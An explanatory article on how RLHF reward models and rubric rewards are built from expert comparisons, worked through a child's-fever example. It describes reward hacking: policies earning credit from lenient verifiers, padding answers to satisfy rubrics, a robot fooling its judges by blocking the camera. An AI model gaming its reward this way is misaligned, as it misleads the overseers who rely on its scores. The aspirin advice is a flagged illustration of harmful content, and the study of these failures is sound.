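# Reward models as approximations of expert judgement, and how flawed feedback reaches the trained model

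## What a reward model is and how it differs from a set of rules

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, or score, that predicts how highly people would rate that answer. Developers train it on records of people choosing between answers, then use its scores to train another model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and receives a score for each, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

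The people who compare the answers usually work from written guidelines, but in the standard procedure the developer fits the reward model to their choices alone. The guidelines affect the model only so far as they affected those choices, so the model is not the guidelines in another form.

Suppose a parent asks a language model what to do about a three-year-old who has had a temperature of 38.7 °C since the morning but is drinking and playing a little. The model produces two answers. The short one says in four sentences that the fever is not dangerous in itself and that the parent should offer drinks, give paracetamol in the dose for the child's weight if she is uncomfortable, and call a doctor if she becomes hard to wake, struggles to breathe, stops drinking or is still feverish after three days. The long one has six paragraphs with headings and a confident tone. Most of it is sound, but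 the fourth paragraph recommends aspirin, which doctors tell parents not to give to children because of its link with Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness of the liver and brain. A paediatrician who reads both answers to the end picks the short one, but the same paediatrician may miss the aspirin advice and pick the long one if she has thirty more pairs to compare before lunch.

These two answers and a record of which one the paediatrician judged better form a preference pair. A developer collects many thousands of these pairs from experts, meaning the people whose judgement the developer treats as the standard, whether specialists or trained contractors. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned the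 language model GPT-3 on good answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. This produced the base policy, where "policy" means the model in training, seen as a source of answers with certain probabilities. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers fitted a reward model with six billion parameters to these comparisons. In the last step, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts, and only the reward model scored its answers. The contractors later preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

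### Why developers learned rewards instead of writing them

Reinforcement learning had its early successes in games, which come with a score. Outside games, somebody has to supply one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that the person who wrote it didn't want. Demonstrations don't help when the robot has a body no human can imitate. For tasks where people can only "recognize" the behaviour they want, the researchers showed them pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better.

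In their best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took one of the researchers less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of the work, compares this with a reward function that the team wrote by hand in two hours. The function multiplied a measure of backward roll by a weighted sum of the robot's height, joint motion and backward slide. It worked, but the team called the result "a lot less elegant". They were judging their own animations, so the comparison is more an illustration than a test.

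People could have scored each clip instead of comparing clips, but Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. Fitting the reward to comparisons also worked much better than fitting it to scores on the simulated robots, though neither method was consistently better on the Atari games.

The difficulty is worse with language, because much of what makes an answer good depends on who is asking and why. Ouyang and colleagues tried to write the criteria down. Their guidelines for the final evaluations warned against overly long or rambling answers and bad real-world advice, and included a procedure for trading off helpfulness against truth and harm. They still told the contractors, "you should use your best judgment." Nathan Lambert gives the general reason in the *Preference Data* chapter of his textbook on RLHF. Telling a good answer from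 a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, and preference data stand in for an objective that nobody can write as a formula.

### How choices become a score

Nearly all reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 about paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that an expert prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

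$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, 2 gives about 88%, and 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

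Fitting means adjusting the network until its predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as well as they can. For a pair in which the expert chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and training lowers its average over all pairs. Say the paediatrician chose the short fever answer. If the network currently scores that answer 1 higher than the long one, the loss is 0.31; if it scores the long one 1 higher, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as strong.

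The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 2.3 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other answers. Developers have to set the zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their contractors' own written answers averaged zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set zero at the average score of the base policy's answers.

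The difference between two answers' scores reflects how often people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. If 55 experts in 100 pick the short fever answer and the other 45 overlook the aspirin and pick the dangerous one, the best-fitting difference is about 0.2. Two harmless answers would get the same difference if 55 experts in 100 preferred the slightly more charming one. If the proportions in the fever example are reversed, the dangerous answer gets the higher score.

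The formula also assumes that a person's preferences fit on one scale. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace this idea back through utilitarian philosophy and control theory and note that economists have never settled whether it holds. They use the term "reward model" for a network that serves in practice as a target for optimisation, and do not claim that it represents human values accurately.

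### Training against the score

Once the reward model exists, the developer looks for a policy whose answers score well without departing too far from the base policy. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

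The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's answers. It is zero if the policy has not changed. The number β is the optimisation strength, and a larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the base policy. Many papers instead put β in front of the penalty, so that a larger β increases it. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 in that position, which corresponds to β = 50 in the formula above.

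The fever answers illustrate the trade-off between the two terms. Suppose they are the only possible answers, the base policy gives each half the time, and a faulty reward model scores the long one 1 point higher. Moving the long answer from 50% to 73% raises the average score by 0.23 and creates a divergence of 0.11. Moving it to 90% raises the average score by 0.40 and creates a divergence of 0.37. With β = 1, the net gains are 0.12 and 0.03, so the smaller shift is better. With β = 5 and the same reward model, they are 0.21 and 0.33, so the policy that recommends aspirin 90% of the time is better.

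A developer can also use the score without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the base policy produces N answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Here N takes the place of β. If one in ten of the base policy's answers is long and confident, and such answers always outscore the rest, then with N = 16 the user receives one of them 81% of the time. Gao and colleagues measure the distance from the base policy with the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives about 1.8 for N = 16 and only about 10 for N = 60,000.

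### What can be lost between the wish and the policy

None of these formulas includes what the developer wants. Written guidelines stand in for the developer's wish, an expert's judgement stands in for the guidelines, a recorded choice stands in for the judgement, and a fitted score stands in for the choice. The policy is trained on that score.

Researchers can knowingly write guidelines that depart from their wishes. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, because training a model to refuse requests raised design problems they left for later. For the final evaluations they reversed the order, saying that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. A contractor could defend choosing the long fever answer under the training guidelines, but that choice would be hard to defend under the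 evaluation guidelines, which treat medical advice as high-stakes. The researchers also acknowledge that the wishes were their own and their customers', and that the contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, did not represent everyone the model would affect.

An expert has to interpret a guideline to reach a judgement. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a principle can be clear and still leave open which facts of a case matter and how much weight it carries against another principle. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, illustrate this with a tired patient who asks for health advice. Three annotators accept the same three principles (be accurate, refer to experts, reduce anxiety) but rank them differently and prefer different answers. In two publicly available safety datasets, Buyl, Khalaf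 and colleagues found that the principles often conflicted or gave no guidance, so the annotators decided. Experts can also fail to see what is in front of them. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging the clips. An expert can miss the aspirin in the fourth paragraph in much the same way.

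The dataset then leaves out much of what the expert did think. It records that the short answer won, but not whether the reason was the aspirin, the length or the calmer tone. Buyl and colleagues add that this record gives little help in judging the same advice in other words. Some labelling interfaces let people mark how strongly they prefer an answer, for example on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before fitting the reward model. OpenAI encouraged contractors to mark ties in its interface, but its researchers then dropped the ties from the reward model's training data. A win is also only relative, so if both fever answers recommended aspirin, one of them would still be recorded as the better one.

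A reward model is fitted to a finite number of recorded choices but has to score every possible answer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) states formally that nobody observes the true reward, and that a proxy calibrated on M comparisons takes its place. Any feature that helps predict the choices will lower the loss, including features no guideline mentions. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the contractors they were fitted to about 72% of the time, and those of other contractors about 70% of the time. Both rates are close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, which was about 73%. Accuracy alone can't show how many of the model's errors come from a bad fit and how many from honest disagreement between contractors.

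Training the policy then produces answers unlike those the experts compared. When Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward only to clips from the beginning of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical rallies. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the "true" score throughout. That score first rose and then fell as they optimised against a second model trained to imitate the first. Buyl and colleagues report a different problem, that reinforcement learning did not reliably carry human annotators' priorities into the policy even when the reward model matched them closely. A rising reward during training is therefore weak evidence that the model is improving, as Lambert and Calandra argue at length in *The Alignment Ceiling*.

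A fault in a trained model can sometimes be traced most of the way back to its source. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging began with their instruction to reward epistemic humility. In their account, contractors tended to favour answers that hedged, the reward model came to score hedging highly, and the policy learned to hedge. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this, but every step is plausible, and none requires a contractor to have made a mistake.

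### A rule and a learned score side by side

Anyone can read the rule "an answer about a child's fever must not recommend aspirin" and point to the sentence that breaks it. A reader can also see that the hand-written backflip function gives height a weight of 0.3. A reward model might give the long fever answer 1.4 and the short one 0.6, with no explanation. Those scores come from billions of parameters, so a developer who wants to know whether length or content made the difference has to change either the length or the content and score the answer again.

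A learned score handles exceptions better than a rule does, at least where the experts have encountered them. For instance, doctors prescribe aspirin to some children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. A rule against aspirin for children fails a correct answer about such a child until somebody adds an exception. Experts who compare answers about Kawasaki disease will choose the right ones without anyone having to state the exception, and the reward model can learn the pattern from their choices. If the data contains no such comparisons, the score depends on which other answers the new one resembles.

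A developer can correct a rule by editing a sentence and can see what has changed. To correct a learned score, the developer has to collect new comparisons and fit the network again. Because all the scores depend on the same parameters, this may also change the scores of answers that have nothing to do with fever. The causes of faults also differ. Shapira and colleagues observe that when a program checks correctness directly, as with unit tests for code, a bias towards bad answers means that somebody specified the check wrongly. In a reward fitted to preferences, a systematic bias comes from the feedback, and the developer has to go back to the people who gave it.

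The difference is perhaps greatest in cases nobody foresaw. If a parent asks whether honey, which can cause botulism in infants, will soothe a feverish six-month-old, the aspirin rule does not apply, and whoever maintains the rules can see the gap. The reward model scores the answer like any other. Nothing in the score shows that no expert ever compared similar answers, and training uses it anyway.

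Written criteria also require judgement. Buyl and colleagues use the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which apply all or nothing, and principles, which have weight and can be outweighed by other principles. The ban on aspirin is a rule. "Not overly long" is closer to a principle, even when a developer puts it into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that can itself serve as a reward. A person or program still has to decide how long is too long for a worried parent at two in the morning.

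## Deciding what to write as rules and what to leave to expert comparison

For each requirement on an answer, a developer must decide how much to write down as rules beforehand and how much to leave to the judgement of whoever evaluates the answer. Developers can combine several forms of supervision, which differ mainly in how much of the standard is written down.

### From a checking program to an overall comparison

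The most explicit option is a program. In mathematics it can compare the final result with a known solution, and in coding it can run the answer against tests. For the fever question, a program could check whether the recommended dose of paracetamol is within the permitted range for the child's weight. It would handle aspirin badly, because a search for the word would reject an answer that warns against aspirin and pass one that recommends it under a brand name.

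When a developer writes a rule that depends on meaning, such as "the answer must not recommend aspirin for a child", a language model decides whether the answer complies. Researchers call this model the verifier, a term also used for programs that check answers. The model is a neural network and can misread the answer.

A rubric combines several such criteria. Some rubrics apply to every prompt, while others contain criteria written for a single prompt, such as this parent's question. The verifier checks the response against each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one number.

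The least explicit option is the expert's overall comparison, which is what ordinary reward models are trained on. Anything the paediatrician notices can affect her choice, including features nobody would have thought to list and features that shouldn't count, such as neat headings.

### Scoring the two fever answers with a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the rubric reward as follows. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive if the criterion describes something the developer wants and negative if it describes something to avoid. The verifier sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and to 0 if it does not. The reward is then

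$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

It always lies between 0 and 1. A small rubric for the fever question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends offering drinks | 2 | yes | yes |
| Recommends paracetamol in the dose for the child's weight | 3 | yes | yes |
| Names signs that mean the parent should call a doctor | 5 | yes | yes |
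| Recommends aspirin | −5 | no | yes |

The short answer scores (2 + 3 + 5 + 5)/15 = 1. The long one loses the five points for aspirin and scores 10/15, or 0.67. An empty answer would score 0.33, because it doesn't recommend aspirin either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical rubrics, uses a formula that subtracts penalties and divides by the positive weights alone, which gives the long answer 0.5 and the empty one 0. Both formulas put the answers in the same order, except that the second sets negative scores to zero.

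The tired paediatrician missed the aspirin in the fourth paragraph, but a competent verifier using this rubric finds it as readily on the thirtieth pair as on the first. The developer can also see which item lowered the long answer's score.

### Written principles in training, 2022 to 2026

Anthropic introduced written principles into this kind of training in 2022 with a method called Constitutional AI. A language model criticised and revised its own answers using a short list of principles. A model then chose the less harmful of two answers according to one of the principles, and the researchers fitted a preference model to those choices. The principles therefore replaced the human judges of harmlessness, but the researchers still trained the policy against a learned score.

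In its 2024 rule-based rewards, OpenAI used the rules more directly. The researchers broke the behaviour they wanted into short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as that a refusal contains an apology or that it sounds judgemental. A language model graded each statement, and the researchers added a weighted sum of the grades to an ordinary reward model's score. Mahmoud and colleagues write that Constitutional AI used one fixed set of principles for all tasks, and that recent work has moved towards rubrics written for each prompt.

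Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic was moving away from simple instructions, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, and towards explaining why its model Claude should act in certain ways. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out this approach, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) grant that clear rules are transparent and predictable, make violations easy to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules miss unforeseen situations, and they do damage when a model follows them rigidly where they no longer serve their purpose. Judgement can adapt to new cases, but it is harder to predict and evaluate.

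Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules because they think that Claude is capable enough to be given the latitude experienced professionals get, and that unexplained rules generalise badly. A model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, may develop a broader habit of protecting itself rather than helping. They still favour rules where errors are very costly, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model.

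The passage cites no experiment for the point about generalisation and calls it a "present understanding". It also concerns how a model should behave, not how to compute a reward. Its conditions for using rules apply fairly well to rewards, and the ban on aspirin meets at least the first of them. The comparison with experienced professionals applies less well, because a hospital can ask a senior doctor to explain her decision, while a developer gets only a number from a reward model.

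### What experts leave out of their stated criteria

The argument for expert comparison depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. If a paediatrician's judgement relies heavily on it, a rubric she writes will capture only part of that judgement. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts' stated criteria help a language model reproduce their scores. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals generated from patents. They rated six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Each expert then filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality, and the reasons for their scores on a few example proposals.

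The researchers used model editing to add this material to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Model editing makes targeted changes to a network and leaves most of it alone. With only the expert's background, the edited model matched the expert's exact score 20% to 39% of the time, depending on the expert. Adding the stated criteria raised accuracy by 2.0 points for one expert, made no difference for another, and lowered it for the other seven. The largest loss was 13.3 points, from 31.7% to 18.3%. Adding the explained examples as well also gave worse results than background alone for seven of the nine experts.

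Lin and colleagues offer tacit knowledge as one possible explanation. They also point out that the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so the criteria may be a later rationalisation or describe a standard that had since shifted. The experiment was small, with one model, one editing method and 438 test proposals spread over nine people, and some of the smaller losses may depend on a handful of scores. No verifier applied the criteria one at a time. The result is a good reason not to assume that an expert's written criteria can replace her judgements, but it doesn't show that a rubric built from those criteria would fail.

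Fine-tuning the model on examples of an expert's scoring sometimes worked better than editing it with background information. For one expert, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 9% to 46%, while editing reached only 20%. For five of the nine experts, however, editing did slightly better. Accuracy also varied by the quality being scored. Across experts, the edited model matched 36% of the scores for technical validity but only 4% of those for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that qualities are easier to learn when the evidence is in the proposal itself. That fits these two results but not the 34% match for market size, which they list among the qualities that require outside knowledge.

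### Credit that the answer did not earn

Even a rubric that covers everything important depends on the verifier that applies it. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how a verifier's mistakes affect the policy trained against it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, as the verifier, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the verifiers' decisions but did not influence training.

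The weak verifier agreed with the panel about 83% of the time on the untrained policy's medical answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit, and calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, was for criteria that all three panel members judged unmet. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

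The 83% applies to answers from before training, and training favours whatever earns credit, including answers that the verifier misreads. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it will be later. Counting wrongly granted and wrongly withheld credit separately helps. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a verifier that the researchers tested and rejected, wrongly granted credit in 37% of its medical decisions and wrongly withheld it in only 1%, so it would have been easy to exploit.

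Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model describe the cause of each of 53,447 wrong credits, then sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the verifier gave credit when the answer met only some of them. Under the fever rubric, for example, an answer that mentions difficulty breathing but not drowsiness could pass as having named the warning signs. In another 35%, the verifier inferred something that the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

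### Requirements that the rubric leaves out

Better verification did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier against those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without one.

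On a seven-point scale, the panel's ratings without the rubric rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The rubrics gave little coverage to most of the qualities that declined. When the researchers classified almost 13,000 rubric items, they found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain layout. Only 8.6% went to items that checked whether a claim was true or whether something unwanted was absent. This is understandable, since a rubric's author can list what a good answer about fever should mention but can hardly list every way it could mislead.

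Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, used only language models as judges, and describe the link between one-sided rubrics and worse answers as a correlation. One of their results seems to conflict with that link. The policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving to the end on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians. But HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and about three quarters of its weight rewards answers for including something, so it is likely to miss much of the same damage.

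### How a sum lets minor points make up for a serious mistake

The small fever rubric ranked the two answers correctly. Suppose the developer now adds six items worth two points each, such as how to dress the child, how to take her temperature and when she can go back to nursery. The long answer covers all six and the short one covers none. The total weight is now 27, and the long answer scores 22/27, or 0.81, against 15/27, or 0.56, for the short one. The rubric now ranks the answer that recommends aspirin first, even though every new item is reasonable and the verifier has made no mistake.

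*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that this arithmetic is a main cause of the trouble with rubric rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics with a weighted sum, then scored it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of detailed, prompt-specific HealthBench criteria that an answer meets. Appropriateness depends on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training did not use, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

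One of the test prompts was "My baby has a fever." The trained policy's 10,890-character reply met neither of the two criteria that physicians had written for the case. The first criterion is that the reply should convey enough urgency without alarm and give a referral that is not "overly verbose, unclear, or indirect". The second is that the model should either find out what it needs to know to judge the urgency or give advice for each likely situation. The physicians were able to write down what mattered most about this answer in just two criteria, which complicates the argument from tacit knowledge.

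The researchers also measured the incentive before any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and rescoring them. Naming an extra item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. Recommending a risky and unnecessary test did not lower the reward.

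The study proposes grouping the criteria so that an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. The longer fever rubric could have one group for the two items on medicines (8 points), one for the warning signs (5), and one for home care, which covers the drinks and the six additions (14). The long answer then loses all 8 points for medicines, but the short one loses all 14 for home care, so the long answer still scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.48. The study therefore adds a failure clause to each group, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. If the home-care group fails whenever an answer recommends an unsafe medicine, the long answer's score drops to 0.19.

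| Training of the 4B model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion on appropriateness added | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the verifier | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
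| Rewritten groups with failure clauses, criterion added | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, so length alone does not explain the fall. Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed incomplete rubrics. The study presents its results as a correction to that view, because grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered about nine points. But adding one missing criterion to the weighted sum recovered about eight, and doing both helped more than either alone. The two explanations look complementary, although the added criterion had an advantage because it covers much the same thing as the physicians' criteria.

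None of these rewards made the policy's answers as appropriate as those of the untrained model, which were more cautious but covered less. Fine-tuning the model to imitate ready-made answers to the same kind of prompts did better, raising appropriateness to 66.3, though it lowered results on a medical exam and a science test. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28 points, but by only 8 when the judge came from the same model family as the training verifier. The effect also varied by field, with a smaller loss in dialogue and science and an improvement in writing.

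Another repair is to use only part of the rubric at each training step. Many items in large rubric collections are templates repeated across prompts, such as "well organised", and a policy can satisfy them everywhere by opening each answer with a tidy summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any single item. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that wasn't used in training scored the policy. On science questions, an 8B model's score from that judge fell 21.5 points from its peak when trained with the full rubric, and 18.0 and 16.4 points with the two dropout settings. The peak was about the same in all three runs, so dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

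### What a readable reward makes possible

Researchers found most of these failures because the rewards were rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort the wrong credits by cause because each credit belonged to a sentence they could read. The edits in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* would work on a learned score too, but with a rubric the researchers could also see which criteria gave credit for a bare mention, and that none forbade the needless test.

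Adding the appropriateness criterion required only a change of text, and it helped under every method of combining the criteria. But the criterion was also flawed, since a second model reviewed a sample of the verifier's complaints about the untrained model's answers and judged about half of them unwarranted.

Developers can look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one language model write a bad answer that meets every criterion. Asked for the capital of France, for example, the model might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new wording. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. On nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics revised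 this way picked the better answer 77% of the time, compared with 70% for rubrics that a model had written in one go. The method finds only defects that the first model can produce and the second recognises, so an expert should still read the revised rubric.

### Assigning each requirement

These findings suggest an order of work, although none of the experiments tested it as a whole.

1. Write each requirement as one sentence and ask at least two experts to apply it separately to the same set of answers. If they agree on which answers comply, it can become a rule or a rubric item. If they still disagree after a rewrite, leave it to comparison. Experts can also disagree with themselves, which needs a test of its own.

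2. Give a program whatever it can reliably decide from the text, such as whether a dose is within the range for the child's weight.

3. Ask whether anything else in the answer could make up for a violation. If not, as with aspirin, give every answer that breaks the rule the lowest reward, whatever its other merits. Subtracting a fixed penalty from a learned score is weaker. If the scores for one prompt are spread over 3 points, a charming answer can earn back a penalty of 1. Include answers about known exceptions, such as Kawasaki disease, when testing the rule.

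4. Put the other requirements that experts agree on into a rubric, with one requirement per item and a clear statement of what the answer has to say. Group items that are of little use without each other. For each item that rewards content, think of an answer that would meet it in a useless or misleading way, and check that it would lose points somewhere.

5. Leave to expert comparison what people recognise but can't define well enough to check, such as tone, proportion and what to leave out. Show the experts whole answers without the rubric, so that they don't simply count items.

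6. Before training, edit good answers to make them worse and see whether the reward falls. Have experts check a sample of the verifier's decisions. During training, repeat the check on the policy's new answers, and have people who can't see the rubric compare them with answers from the base policy. If the rubric score rises while these readers increasingly prefer the base policy, stop training and look for the cause.

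Some requirements need more than one form of supervision. A grader can use a rubric item to check that an answer about fever names the signs that call for a doctor. But someone has to read the whole answer to judge whether a frightened parent would find those signs among ten thousand characters.

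## Collecting expert judgements and testing whether they are consistent

An expert who compares two answers usually marks her choice on a scale. A five-point scale lets her mark a tie, but an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so she must favour one answer. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that designing these interfaces is more an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes affect what experts choose. A developer who buys comparisons from a vendor might receive them in weekly batches over six weeks, and will probably discard more from the early batches, when both sides are still settling the method.

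If two paediatricians choose different answers to a question about fever, the data contain one win for each answer. How the developer should handle the disagreement depends on why the paediatricians disagreed.

### Four reasons why choices differ

The simplest reason is a slip. The paediatrician clicks on the wrong side, or skips the fourth paragraph and misses the aspirin. Slips are the clearest case of label noise, meaning recorded choices that differ from those the same expert would make after careful thought.

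People sometimes make a choice based on an opinion they formed only because somebody asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review sixty years of research on such answers. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were close to random. Many had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later work found that people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate". A paediatrician who has never considered whether a chatbot should comfort a parent before giving doses will still pick an answer, perhaps the one she read first.

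Raters with settled opinions can also disagree because they are answering different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting to the parent. *Athena* (2024), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks, had three people judge an agent's safety and helpfulness. Their agreement was 0.76 for safety but only 0.44 for helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The researchers blamed the lack of a shared definition of helpfulness. Anthropic deliberately left the definition open in an early project, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers let crowdworkers use their own intuitions, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

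Finally, experts can differ in their values. One paediatrician wants every child with doubtful symptoms to see a doctor, and another gives more weight to the harm of needless nights in an emergency department. Each would make the same choice again next month, and neither has made a mistake.

| Reason | Does the expert's own choice change when she sees the pair again? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Often | Exclude the choice or give it less weight |
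| Opinion made up on the spot | Often, especially with new wording or order | Ask a narrower question, or drop the pair if it offers nothing to prefer |
| Different reading of a word | Rarely | Define the word in the guideline and collect the choices again |
| Different values | Rarely | Keep the disagreement in the data |

The wrong remedy for inconsistent judgements can make the data worse. If a developer averages over two readings of "helpful", the resulting score measures neither. If the developer treats a difference in values as carelessness, the data will leave out a view that some users share. An opinion made up on the spot can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. They object to choices that follow the wording or the order of presentation, and to choices with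 no preference behind them.

### What an agreement rate can tell

The usual check is to have two people judge the same pairs and count how often they agree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 73% of the time, the same rate as researchers who compared summaries in an earlier project. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group without a screening test, and its members agreed 77% of the time, so a higher rate does not prove better judgement. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. The team had selected crowdworkers mainly for their writing, guessing that good writers would also judge well.

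Some of this agreement is luck. If each side of the screen wins half the time, two people who toss coins agree on 50% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, subtracts the chance rate $C$ from the observed agreement $A$ and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{A-C}{1-C} = \frac{0.73-0.50}{1-0.50} = 0.46.$$

Recent crowdwork gives similar values. In *SHARD* (2026), a study of safety training, three crowdworkers compared each of 50 pairs and could call a tie. Their kappa for helpfulness was 0.48, although the three gave three different verdicts on only one pair.

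With two further assumptions, an agreement rate yields an error rate. Suppose that one answer in every pair is truly better, and that each rater picks the worse one with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73, \qquad e \approx 0.16.$$

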